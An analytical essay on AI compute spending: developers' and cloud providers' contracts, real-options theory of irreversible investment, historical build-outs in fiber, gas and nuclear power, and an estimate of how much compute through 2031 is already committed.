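Anthropic's operating result went from a profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million. The company blamed the short-term compute and $2.0 billion of noncash charges for matching employees' donations. Without those charges, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. Revenue grew by $5.4 billion from the previous quarter, more than the $4.3 billion rise in compute costs. Buying compute late was expensive, but Anthropic could afford it and might have earned less if it had turned customers away.

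A company can buy compute at short notice only if someone else has already paid for it. SpaceX had the chips, buildings and power in place before Anthropic signed a contract to use them, so Anthropic's late purchase changed who used the machines and probably added few to the world's total. If every AI developer waited to see how much compute it needed, there would be much less spare capacity to rent.

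Anthropic is trying to delay more of its decisions without paying this premium. Under an approach it calls Anthropic Direct, partners secure land, power and buildings, and Anthropic leases chips to put in them (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). It reserves the data center space early and puts off committing to chips until it knows more about what it needs. This leaves most of the spending uncommitted for longer, provided suppliers still have chips to sell when Anthropic decides.

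### What OpenAI, Oracle and Microsoft have promised

OpenAI has signed for more cloud compute than Anthropic. AIStockWire counts $730.4 billion, including about $300 billion with Oracle and a $250 billion commitment to Microsoft's cloud from October 2025. OpenAI has no public filings, so the tally relies on company announcements and suppliers' filings. Those sources don't include cancellation terms for $688 billion of the total. The other $42.4 billion, with CoreWeave and the chipmaker Cerebras, is partly cancellable. The share of OpenAI's commitments that it can't cancel could therefore be close to zero or well above Anthropic's.

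Changes in OpenAI's total spending plans are a poor measure of how many data centers companies will build. In November 2025 Sam Altman spoke of about $1.4 trillion of commitments over eight years. In February 2026 CNBC reported that OpenAI was telling investors to expect about $600 billion of compute spending by 2030. Part of the difference comes from the shorter period, and OpenAI could plan to spend less without cancelling any contract. It has since signed for new sites, including the Ohio campus.

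Oracle is the main intermediary between OpenAI and the owners of the data centers. It expects OpenAI to pay it for compute, but it owes rent to landlords such as Crusoe even if OpenAI pays late or not at all. At the end of November 2025, Oracle reported $248 billion of lease commitments that had not yet begun, nearly all for data centers and cloud capacity, with terms of 15 to 19 years. Its $300 billion contract with OpenAI reportedly runs for about five years. Even if OpenAI pays in full, Oracle could need to find customers for the buildings for a decade or more after the contract ends.

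Other sites probably follow the same pattern, because a landlord needs many years of rent to recover the cost of a building, while an AI developer has little idea what it will need after 2030. The lease on a site therefore often runs longer than the developer's commitment to use it. Adding up every contract in the chain counts some spending twice, since Oracle uses part of OpenAI's payments to pay its own landlords.

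In February 2025, the investment bank TD Cowen reported that Microsoft had cancelled leases for a couple of hundred megawatts with at least two landlords, citing delays to buildings and power. It also reported that Microsoft had abandoned letters of intent for more than 1 GW. In March, the bank estimated that the abandoned projects in the United States and Europe totalled about 2 GW and said that Google and Meta had taken over some of the capacity. These figures came from the bank's industry contacts, not from Microsoft.

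If TD Cowen was right, Microsoft gave up far more capacity under letters of intent than under signed leases, and it used landlords' delays to get out of leases that might otherwise have been binding. The transfer of some of this capacity to Google and Meta did not reduce the world's compute. Microsoft may have regretted some of these decisions, since by October 2025 it expected to be short of capacity until at least mid-2026.

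### If a customer stops paying

New users took up the Microsoft projects in a growing market, and Microsoft could easily have paid for the projects. A customer that ran out of money would be a harder case, and the effect on physical capacity would depend mainly on how far along each project was.

Chips that are already running would probably stay in use after a default. If Anthropic defaulted on its Broadcom leases, the chips' owner would have a strong incentive to rent them to someone else, because it would already have spent most of the money. A lender that seized chips from a bankrupt rental company would have the same incentive. The chips might sit idle for some months while lawyers settled who could use them and engineers installed another customer's software. The new customer might also pay much less.

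Sites under construction are more vulnerable. Many suppliers borrow against a customer's contract, so lenders may stop lending if they doubt that the customer will pay. Anthropic now warns investors that capacity from such suppliers "may be delayed, repriced, reduced, or not delivered." A building with power but no chips could stand empty until another tenant takes it, but a site with only foundations might never open. A non-cancellable contract might not prevent this, because the supplier would have a claim against a company that couldn't pay it.

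Google, Amazon and Microsoft have their own models to train and many other cloud customers, so they could probably use or resell much of whatever capacity Anthropic gave back. Oracle and the smaller chip-rental companies depend more on a few customers.

OpenAI and Anthropic account for about 89 percent of the $1.57 trillion of contracts in AIStockWire's tally. Microsoft, the next-largest buyer, has signed for $70.9 billion, about a tenth of OpenAI's total. If one of the two developers failed because of its own mistakes, the other would probably want many of its machines. But if both cut back because demand for AI had fallen, no customer of similar size would be left. Rents would have to fall until smaller or less profitable users filled the existing machines, and builders would have little reason to finish new ones. The main harm would therefore be less new compute two or three years after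 the default.

Suppliers would usually try to renegotiate first. Google and Amazon have a further reason to avoid bankrupting Anthropic because they own shares in it. Both have also promised it more money, with conditions. Amazon will provide up to $15 billion as Anthropic reaches milestones for compute capacity. Google will provide up to $20 billion but can delay funding tied to revenue targets, so that money might be unavailable when Anthropic most needed it.

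So far, renegotiation has mostly made the contracts larger. Between the September draft and the November filing, Anthropic's minimum payments to Google rose from $111.1 billion to $121.3 billion, and those to Microsoft rose from $31.4 billion to $44.9 billion. In a slump, renegotiation would probably shrink or delay the payments. If Google let Anthropic spread the $121.3 billion evenly over ten years instead of a little over seven, Anthropic would owe the same total, but its average yearly payment would fall from $16.5 billion to $12.1 billion. At unchanged prices, it would also use about a quarter less of Google's capacity each year. If no other customer wanted that capacity, Google could order fewer chips and put off new buildings, even though Anthropic had cancelled none of its commitment.

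## Why firms commit early and why finished capacity keeps running

Anthropic has signed compute contracts that run into the 2040s, although nobody can say with confidence what a data center will earn in 2029. Economists have studied decisions like this since the early 1980s, and they usually advise waiting. Their theory also helps explain why AI companies often commit early instead.

*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) shows that a rule taught in business schools fails when a firm can't recover its money after investing and could have waited to learn more first. The rule is that a firm should invest if a project's expected income, discounted to today's money, is at least as large as its cost. The standard account of the full argument is *Investment under Uncertainty*, a 1994 book by Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck.

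Money spent on an asset is hard to recover when only one industry can use it. In Pindyck's example, the owner of a steel plant can sell it to another steel company, but if demand for steel has fallen, the plant will be worth no more to the buyer than to the seller. Similarly, AI chips are easy to resell while compute is scarce, but if demand for compute falls and the owner needs to sell, other AI companies will want them less too.

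### A campus worth 70 or 20

Suppose a campus costs 40 and takes a year to build. When it opens, it will be worth 70 if demand for AI is strong and 20 if it is weak, with equal chances. (These are values after paying the running costs. With a unit of $1 billion, the campus would be about a gigawatt.) The company discounts future money at 10 percent a year. If it commits now, the project is worth

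(0.5 × 70 + 0.5 × 20) / 1.1 − 40 = 0.9.

That is slightly above zero, so the business-school rule would approve it. But the company could also wait a year, see how demand turns out, and build only in the good case. It would then pay 40 a year from now and open the campus a year after that:

0.5 × (70 / 1.1 − 40) / 1.1 = 10.7.

Waiting is worth far more because it avoids the bad case, in which the company spends 40 on something worth 20. The difference of 9.8 is the *option value* of keeping the choice open, which the company gives up when it commits. If the company had to build now or never, it would have no option to lose, and 0.9 would be reason enough to build.

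Committing now beats waiting only if the campus costs less than about 22, a little over half of what it is worth on average. In *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1982), McDonald and Siegel modeled projects whose cost and value both keep changing, and similarly found that it can be best to wait until a project is worth twice what it costs.

The decision also affects how much compute exists. A company that waits builds the campus only if demand is strong, but one that commits early builds it either way, so its compute in the second year no longer depends on demand in the first.

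### A rival with a head start

The company in the example loses nothing by waiting except time. Now suppose a rival builds first and signs up the best customers. If this cuts the good case from 70 to 45 for a company that waits, waiting is worth

0.5 × (45 / 1.1 − 40) / 1.1 = 0.4,

and committing, at 0.9, is the better choice. Economists call this *pre-emption*. The rival has to do a lot of damage for it to matter here, since waiting remains better until the good case falls below about 46, a third less than the original 70.

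When two companies are identical, the result depends on what each expects the other to do. Suppose each campus is worth 70 in the good case if both companies build at the same time. If each expects the other to commit, both commit and get 0.9, although each would get 10.7 if both waited. If they trusted each other, both could wait, unless a head start made the leader's campus worth more than about 92 in the good case. Then each would want to go first, whatever the other had promised.

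*Can Greater Uncertainty Hasten Investment?* (Mason and Weeds, 2003) analyses a fuller version in which two firms choose when to invest and demand changes continuously. Pre-emption reduces the option value of waiting and can remove it completely. The leader also invests earlier than is best for the two firms together, because it ignores the harm to its rival. Under some conditions, more uncertainty makes the leader invest even sooner, probably because the follower becomes more cautious and leaves the leader alone in the market for longer.

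Fear of a rival can also discourage investment. *Racing with a rearview mirror* (Klein, Marlats and Ménager, 2026) models a race for an invention in which results arrive some time after the money is spent. If competitors have recently invested heavily, one of them may already have won without anyone knowing, so later investors hold back until that risk has passed. When the delay is long enough, investment comes in bursts with complete pauses between them. The pauses depend on a single winner taking everything, but several AI companies can sell similar models at once, so the effect is probably weaker for data centers.

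AI executives talk as though being late is the bigger danger. In July 2024 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that the risk of underinvesting was dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting, partly because Google could put the infrastructure to other uses. If other uses raise the bad case from 20 to 35, committing now is worth 7.7 instead of 0.9. Waiting then becomes the worse choice if the rival cuts the good case by only a tenth, from 70 to about 63. A large company with many uses for its computers should therefore commit earlier than a developer that depends entirely on AI, even if both expect the same demand.

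Companies can also commit in stages. Suppose the firm spends 5 of the 40 now on land and a power connection, and the other 35 a year later if demand is strong. If this early start limits the rival's damage, so that the good case is worth 60, the plan is worth

−5 + 0.5 × (60 / 1.1 − 35) / 1.1 = 3.9.

That is better than committing to everything (0.9) or to nothing (0.4). Companies do roughly this when they reserve turbine slots before they have a builder, or lease data center space before they choose the chips. Pindyck describes projects like these as a chain of options, in which paying for each stage gives the company the right to start the next. An early stage can be worth paying for when the whole project looks likely to lose money, if it is the only way to find out whether the rest will be profitable.

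### What long build times do

Long lead times would seem to make companies more cautious, since they have to pay for years before earning anything. Majd and Pindyck formalized this view in *Time to Build, Option Value, and Investment Decisions* (working paper 1985, journal article 1987).

In their main example, a factory costs $6 million and the company can spend at most $1 million a year, so construction takes six years. That spending is worth $5.65 million in today's money. The value of a finished factory varies unpredictably, with a standard deviation of 20 percent a year, and each year without the factory costs the company 6 percent of that value in lost earnings. The company should start only if a finished factory would be worth at least $11.02 million today, about double its cost. If it could build the factory overnight, $8.6 million would be enough. Doubling the uncertainty raises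 the threshold for the six-year project to $24.53 million.

The threshold then falls quickly as the company spends the money. With $3 million left to pay, the company should continue if a finished factory is worth at least $5.21 million, and with $1 million left, $1.82 million is enough. A project that barely qualified at the start could lose more than four-fifths of its value during construction and still be worth finishing. This applies less to an AI campus, whose owner still has most of the chips to pay for when the buildings are nearly done.

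Other economists found that long build times can have the opposite effect. *Time-to-Build and Capacity Choice* (Bar-Ilan, Sulem and Zanello, 2000) studies an electricity company that must keep up with growing but unpredictable demand. Idle capacity costs the company $100 per kilowatt a year, and a shortfall costs $250 per kilowatt. The paper compares a nearly predictable market with a very uncertain one, for plants that take one year to build and for plants that take eight.

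If a plant takes one year to build, uncertainty makes the company start its next plant about a year later and build it bigger, at about 1,270 megawatts instead of 920. If it takes eight years, uncertainty makes the company start slightly earlier and hardly changes the plant's size. A company that can build quickly worries mainly about idle plants, because it can fix a shortage soon after it appears. If building takes eight years, a shortage could also last for years, so the company has reason to order early as well as to wait. Bar-Ilan and colleagues compare this to pre-emption, since in both cases the company accepts the risk of having too much capacity.

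Avner Bar-Ilan and William Strange reached a similar conclusion about timing in 1996. Maoz (2008) reworked their model in *Time-to-Build and the Inverse U-Shape Investment-Uncertainty Relationship* and found that when build times are long, some uncertainty encourages investment, but a lot discourages it.

The two sides differ mainly in what they assume happens to a company that builds late. In Majd and Pindyck's example, the company loses some earnings but can still take the opportunity later. Bar-Ilan and colleagues' electricity company must serve its customers and pays a penalty whenever it can't. AI developers are somewhere in between. They don't have to serve everyone, but a developer that runs short must turn customers away or pay extra for compute at short notice, as Anthropic did in 2026.

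The speeding-up effect is also small, as the electricity company's figures imply that uncertainty brings its eight-year projects forward by only weeks. Long lead times therefore remove a reason to wait more than they create a reason to rush. Sarkar and Zhang (2013), in *Implementation lag and the investment decision*, found that longer lags normally make companies more reluctant to invest, but that this can reverse if the project is easy enough to undo or its value is growing fast enough. AI data centers have recently had both advantages, but a slump would remove both at once.

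Long build times alone don't make companies order early. Chip factories take longer to build than any other part of the supply chain, yet TSMC was more cautious than its customers because, unlike the electricity company, it doesn't bear most of the losses from a shortage.

Evidence from ordinary industries favors waiting. Leahy and Whited's *The Effect of Uncertainty on Investment* (1996) found that US manufacturers invested less when they faced more uncertainty, as the theory of irreversible investment suggests. But most manufacturers aren't racing a few well-funded rivals for a new market, so this result is a weak guide to AI.

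### Why a losing data center stays on

Suppose the company commits and demand turns out to be weak. It has spent 40 on a campus worth 20. The investment was a mistake, but closing the campus would turn a loss of 20 into a loss of 40. The 40 is a *sunk cost*, which the owner can't recover whatever it does next, so it should look only at future income and future costs. It should keep the campus running as long as

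yearly income > yearly costs it would avoid by closing.

For a gigawatt campus, most of the money is in costs that closing would not avoid.

| Cost | Rough size | Would closing avoid it? |
|---|---|---|
| Land, buildings, cooling and electrical plant | $15 billion | No |
| Chips and racks | $32 billion | No, except for what a sale would bring |
| Interest on debt | Depends on the loan | No |
| Minimum grid charges | $0.1 billion a year on terms like Ohio's | Not during the contract |
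| Electricity | $0.5 billion a year | Yes |
| Staff, repairs and spare parts | $0.5 billion a year (assumed) | Mostly |

The construction costs are Bernstein's figures from June 2026. The electricity figure assumes the whole site draws a gigawatt all year at Houston's grid price of 5.5 cents per kilowatt-hour. On these assumptions, the owner could avoid about $1 billion a year by closing. Epoch AI put the full annual cost, including depreciation of the chips and buildings, at about $8.5 billion. Income could therefore fall almost 90 percent below the level needed to justify building the campus before the owner had a reason to switch it off.

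This threshold depends on the type of power supply. Solar power with batteries is expensive, but the owner pays for nearly all of it in advance, so the finished site is very cheap to run. Rented gas units cost about as much overall, but the site's owner can stop buying fuel and eventually return the units, so the gas site would probably close first in a slump.

Owners sometimes keep going even when income falls below running costs. Pindyck describes a model by Dixit in which a firm pays *k* to enter a market and *l* to leave it. It has running costs of *w* a year and a discount rate of *ρ*. If the firm knows that prices won't change, it should enter when its yearly income *P* is above *w* + *ρk* and leave when it is below *w* − *ρl*. For a campus that costs 40 to build, 1 to close and 1 a year to run, and that lasts forever, a 10 percent discount rate gives

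enter if *P* > 5; leave if *P* < 0.9.

At prices between 0.9 and 5, nobody has a reason to build a new campus or close an old one. The range is wider if prices may change, because an owner that closes a campus might later have to pay to reopen it. Many copper mines dug in the 1970s stayed open in the mid-1980s for this reason, even though real copper prices had fallen to their lowest since the Great Depression, and their output pushed prices down further.

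Data centers that stayed on through an AI slump would push down the price of compute in the same way. Total compute would hold up for only a few years, because chips fail and become outdated, and replacing them means spending most of the original cost again. An owner may keep running old chips that will never earn back their purchase price, since that money is already spent, but still refuse to buy new ones.

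The potential scale of overinvestment in AI is growing. Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, cite a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI-related capital spending would reach about $765 billion in 2026 and $1.6 trillion in 2031. They argue that AI is a real technological revolution, but that some parts of the industry, such as speculative data center projects, show signs of a bubble. Three earlier American build-outs also combined a useful technology with far too much investment.

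### Fiber that waited for customers

Congress opened US telephone markets to more competition in 1996. Over the next five years, telecom companies put more than $500 billion into fiber-optic cable, switches and wireless networks, much of it borrowed. Internet traffic was doubling about once a year, but WorldCom, which ran a large part of the internet's backbone, helped spread the claim that it was doubling every 100 days, which would mean growing more than twelvefold a year. Several companies laid cable along the same routes, each hoping to capture the traffic before the others could.

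Digging accounts for most of the cost of a fiber route, so builders laid many more strands than they had customers for. This fits an older result Pindyck describes, that uncertainty about demand leads companies to add capacity in bigger steps when large additions are cheaper per unit than small ones. Analysts estimated in 2001 and 2002 that carriers were using less than 5 percent of the new fiber.

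The large amount of idle fiber is consistent with the idea that finished capacity keeps running, because that fiber was unfinished. A strand carries no data until someone installs lasers and other electronics at its ends. Unused fiber was more like a data center building without chips, and its owners had no reason to spend more on it until they found a buyer for the capacity.

The networks already in service kept running. Global Crossing, which owned cables across the Atlantic and Pacific, went bankrupt in January 2002 with about $12 billion of debt. It kept serving customers, and in 2003 a Singapore company completed its purchase of a 61.5 percent stake for $250 million. The new owner could charge much less and still make money, because earlier investors had paid for the construction.

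The investment fixed the routes and gave the United States more long-distance capacity than it could use for years. It largely left open who would own that capacity and what it would carry. YouTube opened in 2005 and Netflix began streaming in 2007, well after several of the builders had failed. The investment also did little for the connections between the long-distance network and people's homes, and the surplus of long-distance capacity could not make up for the shortage of home connections. About 3 percent of American adults had home broadband in mid-2000, and the share did not reach roughly half until 2007.

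Glass fiber lasts for decades, and better electronics made each strand more useful while it sat in the ground. An AI chip left in a warehouse for five years, however, would lose most of its value. After an AI crash, the buildings and power connections could sit unused until new demand arrived, as the fiber did, but AI companies would have to find users for the chips quickly.

### Gas plants that ran when gas was cheap

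Independent power companies rushed to build gas plants in the same years. Gas was cheap, many states were opening their electricity markets to competition, and a plant took only two or three years to build. Developers reserved turbines in bulk, sometimes before they had chosen the sites. The United States added about 237 GW of gas capacity between 2000 and 2010, most of it in the first half of the decade, including 57 GW in 2002 alone.

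The builders had misjudged both demand and fuel prices. Too many plants opened at once, and the price of gas rose from a little over $2 per million British thermal units in 1999 to almost $9 in 2005. NRG and Mirant, two of the largest builders, went bankrupt in 2003, and Calpine followed in 2005 with about $22 billion of debt. Developers also cancelled many projects they had announced but not started, and some paid fees to get out of turbine orders.

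The finished gas plants survived their owners' bankruptcies, but they didn't run all the time. Combined-cycle plants, the most efficient type, produced about 40 percent of their maximum output in 2008. Fuel is most of the cost of running a gas plant, so its owner saves a lot by switching it off for a night or a season. Owners run finished capacity when it earns more than it costs to operate, which is why data centers stay on in a slump and why many of these plants were off whenever coal was cheaper.

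Then drilling companies learned to extract gas from shale, and the price of gas fell below $3 in 2012. The gas plants were already built, so power companies could switch from coal without much new construction. By 2022 combined-cycle plants were running at about 57 percent of capacity. Gas supplied about 40 percent of American electricity that year, up from 16 percent in 2000.

The turbines ordered around 2000 made a large switch to gas possible, and fuel prices determined when it happened. For a company with a data center, by contrast, electricity is a small part of its costs, so it will rarely want to leave working chips idle. But it can change what it runs on them as quickly as the power companies switched fuels.

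### Reactors that stopped halfway

US utilities ordered 41 nuclear reactors in 1973, a record for a single year. Electricity demand had been growing by about 7 percent a year, a rate that doubles demand every decade, and reactors took so long to build that utilities had to order them well ahead. The government's Atomic Energy Commission expected about 1,000 reactors by 2000.

Demand growth then fell to 2 or 3 percent a year after the 1973 oil crisis. Construction costs rose as interest rates climbed and regulators required design changes, especially after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. Seventy-five reactors that utilities started building between 1966 and 1977 cost, on average, about three times the original estimates. Utilities cancelled more than 100 reactors, including every one ordered after 1973.

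Some cancellations came very late. Consumers Power abandoned its Midland plant in Michigan in 1984, after spending about $4 billion and finishing about 85 percent of the work. The estimated cost of finishing kept rising, so the utility could spend another billion dollars without getting much closer to the end. Majd and Pindyck's example would suggest completing a project this far along unless its value has collapsed, but it assumes that the company knows how much it still has to spend. In a later paper, Pindyck studied uncertain completion costs using the decision to start or continue a nuclear plant in the 1980s, because the cost of such a project can be more uncertain than its benefits.

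The Washington Public Power Supply System finished only one of the five reactors it started. In 1983 it defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds for two of the others. The finished reactor began producing power in 1984 and still runs. The bondholders' losses had no effect on whether the reactor was worth operating.

Unlike reactor orders from the 1970s, finished reactors were therefore a reliable guide to future capacity. About a hundred of them have supplied close to a fifth of American electricity since around 1990. Their output also grew without new orders. Operators learned to refuel faster and avoid breakdowns, which raised the average reactor's output from less than 60 percent of its maximum in 1980 to about 90 percent by the early 2000s, an increase of more than half.

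Most AI campuses take two or three years to build, so costs and demand have less time to change than they did for a reactor that took ten. Their builders can also better estimate the cost of the remaining work, since most of it is buying chips. But as with reactors, a government can still refuse permission at the end. The Long Island Lighting Company finished its Shoreham reactor in New York at a cost of about $6 billion, but the state and the county would not support an evacuation plan. In 1989 the company agreed to hand the plant to the state for one dollar, and the plant never sold any power commercially. Project Jupiter in New Mexico has a similar problem, with finished buildings but no air permit, though a milder one because its owners could still move the chips elsewhere.

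## How much of the coming years' compute is already settled

Since finished reactors proved a better guide to future capacity than ordered ones, an estimate of future compute should start with machines that already work and count only a fraction of the rest. Climate science has a method for this. Davis, Caldeira and Matthews (2010) asked how much carbon dioxide the world's existing power plants, vehicles and factories would emit if people ran them until they wore out and built no new ones that burned fossil fuels. Tong (2019), in *Committed emissions from existing energy infrastructure jeopardize 1.5C target*, gives that estimate as roughly 500 billion tonnes and describes later studies that also counted proposed plants.

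The same approach gives the *committed compute* for a future year *t*:

*C<sub>t</sub>* = *S<sub>t</sub>* + *p<sub>b</sub>B<sub>t</sub>* + *p<sub>h</sub>H<sub>t</sub>*

*S* is the part of today's stock that will still be working. *B* is capacity under construction that should open by then, and *p<sub>b</sub>* is its chance of opening on time. *H* is capacity under hard contract at sites where construction has not started, and *p<sub>h</sub>* is its chance of opening on time. The *settled share* is *C<sub>t</sub>* divided by a forecast of all the compute working that year.

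### Counting each campus once

If Crusoe, Oracle and OpenAI each counted the roughly one million H100-equivalents at Abilene, their figures would add up to about three million. Contract totals overlap too. Galileo Research (2026) puts Oracle's backlog at $523 billion, which presumably includes OpenAI's $300 billion.

The safest rule is to count machines by site and ignore who holds the contract. Site lists still need checking, because the one Epoch AI published in June 2026 contains a leftover test entry with the same figures as Google's data center in Omaha. Including that entry would add 320,000 nonexistent H100-equivalents to a total for the end of 2027.

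### About 40 million H100-equivalents today

At the end of November 2026, Epoch AI was tracking 99 data centers with 15.7 GW of power for computing equipment. The five with the most compute had 4.85 million H100-equivalents on 4.4 GW, or about 1.1 million per gigawatt. At that ratio, all 99 would have about 17 million. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that the database covers 46 percent of the world's AI compute, which implies a world total of about 37 million. The 90 percent range for coverage is 30 to 79 percent, so the total could be from 22 to 57 million.

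Chip sales give a similar number. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and perhaps 16 million of them were running. If the running stock grew two- to threefold in 2026, it would reach 32 to 48 million. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Epoch AI uses the same sales data to estimate its coverage. Still, 40 million is a reasonable round figure for the end of 2026.

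Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its sales data puts the typical life of an AI chip at three to six years. If chips last five years, the roughly 5 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2024 will be retired by the end of 2029, and all 40 million will be retired by the end of 2031. Retirements therefore matter a great deal to a five-year projection, although they barely affect today's total, since Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* notes that the last two years of shipments make up most of it.

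### What builders have started

Epoch AI's June list gives dated plans for each site, which add up to about 13 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 and 21 million at the end of 2027. The total rises to 27 million on January 1, 2028, because Epoch AI gave that date for several large openings, including Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana. In October, Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* cut the planned size of another large site, QTS Cedar Rapids in Iowa, from 3.7 million to 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

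After that cut, the listed sites should add 7 to 13 million H100-equivalents during 2027, depending on how the January openings are treated. The midpoint is 10 million. The list covers about a third of the world's compute, so if other sites are growing at the same rate, about 30 million are under construction worldwide for 2027.

Campuses already under construction should add more compute in 2028. They include Frontier, Project Jupiter and Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, which Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) projects will be the largest of all, at 2.3 GW. The known campuses have about 9 GW still to come after 2027, or roughly 22 million H100-equivalents at Frontier's planned 2.6 million per gigawatt. Doubling that to allow for unlisted sites gives about 45 million, which brings the total under construction to 75 million. The multiplier is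 smaller here because enormous campuses are easier to find than ordinary data centers.

Hard contracts add little to this. AIStockWire's $1.57 trillion of compute contracts, spread over eight years at $10 billion per gigawatt a year, would pay for about 20 GW. About 34 GW is already running worldwide and another 30 GW is under construction, so existing projects could supply all of it. *H* should therefore include only contracts for sites where construction has not started, such as the later phases of OpenAI's Ohio campus. No reliable total exists for these contracts, so the estimates for them are the weakest numbers in the calculation. Allowing 5 GW by 2029 and 15 GW by 2031, at 3 million and then 4 million H100-equivalents per gigawatt, gives 15 million H100-equivalents by 2029 and 60 million by 2031.

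Company budgets offer a rough check on the scale. Kuehn and Chawla's *Behind the Billions* lists 2026 investment plans of $220 billion at Amazon, $195–205 billion at Google's parent Alphabet, $175 billion at Microsoft and $130–145 billion at Meta. With about $50 billion from Oracle, the total is some $780 billion. If three-quarters of that goes to AI, it would pay for about 15 GW at Epoch AI's figure of $38 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* estimates that these five companies own 71 percent of AI compute, which implies about 22 GW worldwide. At 1.1 million H100-equivalents per gigawatt, that is about 24 million, which matches the growth from 16 to 40 million. The close match is partly luck, since some of the money pays for sites that open later.

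### How often sites open on time

Announcements are a bad guide to how much data center capacity will be built. Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) tracked 377 proposals for campuses of more than 100 megawatts, totaling 306 GW. By the start of 2026, 12 percent of those announced from 2021 to 2024 had a first phase running, 48 percent were stalled, delayed or uncertain, and 3 percent had been cancelled. Uptime Institute expects half of all the proposals to go ahead and half of those to reach their planned power, and concludes that the world will use 25 percent of the planned capacity. That seems a little low, because campuses that fall short will still use some power.

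Companies that have never operated a data center account for 145 GW of the 277 GW of planned capacity that Aurora Energy Research is tracking, according to the newsletter Data Center Richness.

Projects under construction do better, but estimates of how much better vary. occamedge's *Confronting the Datacenter Delay Dilemma* reports that 26 percent of the projects due in 2025 slipped, and that nearly half of those planned for 2026 in the United States could be delayed or cancelled. SemiAnalysis rejects claims of that size, which it blames on people treating unfounded press releases as real projects, but agrees that some delays are real. SynMax, which monitors construction by satellite, found signs of delay at 40 percent of AI sites. Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* reports that the companies deny it.

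SynMax also checked its own record in *How accurate is our data center forecasting*. In September 2025, it had forecasts for 168 projects, totaling 11 GW, that were supposed to open by June 2026. Of the capacity with a reported opening date earlier than SynMax thought possible, 99 percent failed to open in time. SynMax sells these forecasts, so it has a reason to present them well, but the result fits the pattern at Stargate, where the published dates were usually too early.

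As a similar check, the table compares the forecasts in Epoch AI's June list for six of the largest sites with Epoch's estimates at the end of November, in H100-equivalents.

| Site | Forecast in June 2026 | Estimate in late November |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 1.1 million by July 1 | 1.48 million |
| Abilene | 1.0 million by November 1 | 1.02 million |
| Meta Prometheus | 1.0 million by October 1 | 0.77 million |
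| QTS Cedar Rapids | 0.99 million by November 15 | At most 0.77 million |
| New Carlisle | 0.82 million by June 21 | 0.82 million, reached around October 19 |
| Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta | 0.74 million by June 14 | 0.77 million |

The figure for Cedar Rapids is an upper limit, because the site was missing from Epoch AI's list of the five largest. Together the six sites were expected to have 5.65 million by mid-November, and at the end of the month they had between 4.85 and 5.62 million, or 86 to 99 percent of that. Errors at individual sites were larger but partly offset each other, since Colossus 2 grew faster than expected and Prometheus grew more slowly. The percentages may also be too high, because Epoch AI generates its list of changes automatically, and an entry like Abilene's for November 1 may mean only that a planned date has passed.

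Estimates of what is already running can also be wrong. Epoch AI raised its figure for a Huawei site in Wuhu from 76,000 to 97,000 H100-equivalents on November 1, then cut it to 53,000 five days later. It says its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80 percent of the time. Its database began in November 2025 with 13 sites, which Epoch AI estimated covered about 15 percent of the world's compute. Much of the growth in its totals since then comes from finding more sites through better searching.

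On this evidence, an 80 percent chance of finishing on time seems fair for construction due in 2027. A 90 percent chance of finishing by 2029 is reasonable for the same projects, since they will have had at least another year. For contracted sites where construction hasn't started, Uptime Institute's 50 percent is a sensible starting point.

### How fast the total may grow

Forecasting total compute is the hardest part. Capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), which summarizes Epoch AI's data. At that rate, 40 million H100-equivalents would become almost 16 billion by the end of 2031. Even at Frontier's ratio, they would need about 6,000 GW, roughly twice the world's present electricity use. Growth has to slow before then unless chips become far more efficient.

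In May 2026 Epoch AI expected AI compute to grow two- to threefold a year. The big cloud companies were increasing their investment by about 70 percent a year, and AI chips have historically given about 30 percent more computing per dollar each year. But Epoch AI found that the companies' investment was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, so further growth at that rate would depend on borrowing or much higher revenue.

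The central forecast here is that compute will double every year, reaching 80 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2027, 320 million in 2029 and 1.28 billion in 2031. At 4 million H100-equivalents per gigawatt, the 2031 total would need 320 GW, slightly more than all the projects in Uptime Institute's tally. Goldman Sachs's forecast that AI investment will roughly double between 2026 and 2031 implies slower growth. With the same 30 percent yearly improvement in chips, compute would reach about 76 million in 2027, 208 million in 2029 and 484 million in 2031. If compute instead grew 2.5-fold a year, the middle of Epoch AI's range, it would reach 100 million, 625 million and 3.9 billion in those years.

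### Four-fifths of 2027, a third of 2029

The table puts these pieces together for the central forecast, in millions of H100-equivalents at the end of each year.

| | 2027 | 2029 | 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's chips still working | 40 | 35 | 0 |
| Under construction, after discount | 24 | 67.5 | 67.5 |
| Hard contracts, after discount | 0 | 7.5 | 30 |
| Committed compute | 64 | 110 | 97.5 |
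| Forecast of all compute | 80 | 320 | 1,280 |
| **Settled share** | **80%** | **34%** | **8%** |

Committed compute is higher in 2031 than in 2027, but the settled share is lower because the forecast grows sixteenfold between those years. If investment stopped tomorrow, companies would still finish some of what they have started, and the settled share would approach 100 percent of a much smaller total. A low share for 2031 therefore reflects high expected growth more than weak commitments today.

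Changing one assumption at a time shows which ones matter most.

| Changed assumption | 2027 | 2029 | 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 34% | 8% |
| Investment grows as Goldman Sachs expects | 84% | 53% | 20% |
| Compute grows 2.5-fold a year | 64% | 18% | 2% |
| Half of construction opens on time | 69% | 25% | 5% |
| All construction opens on time | 88% | 37% | 8% |
| Chips last three years | 73% | 23% | 2% |
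| Chips last six years | 80% | 35% | 9% |

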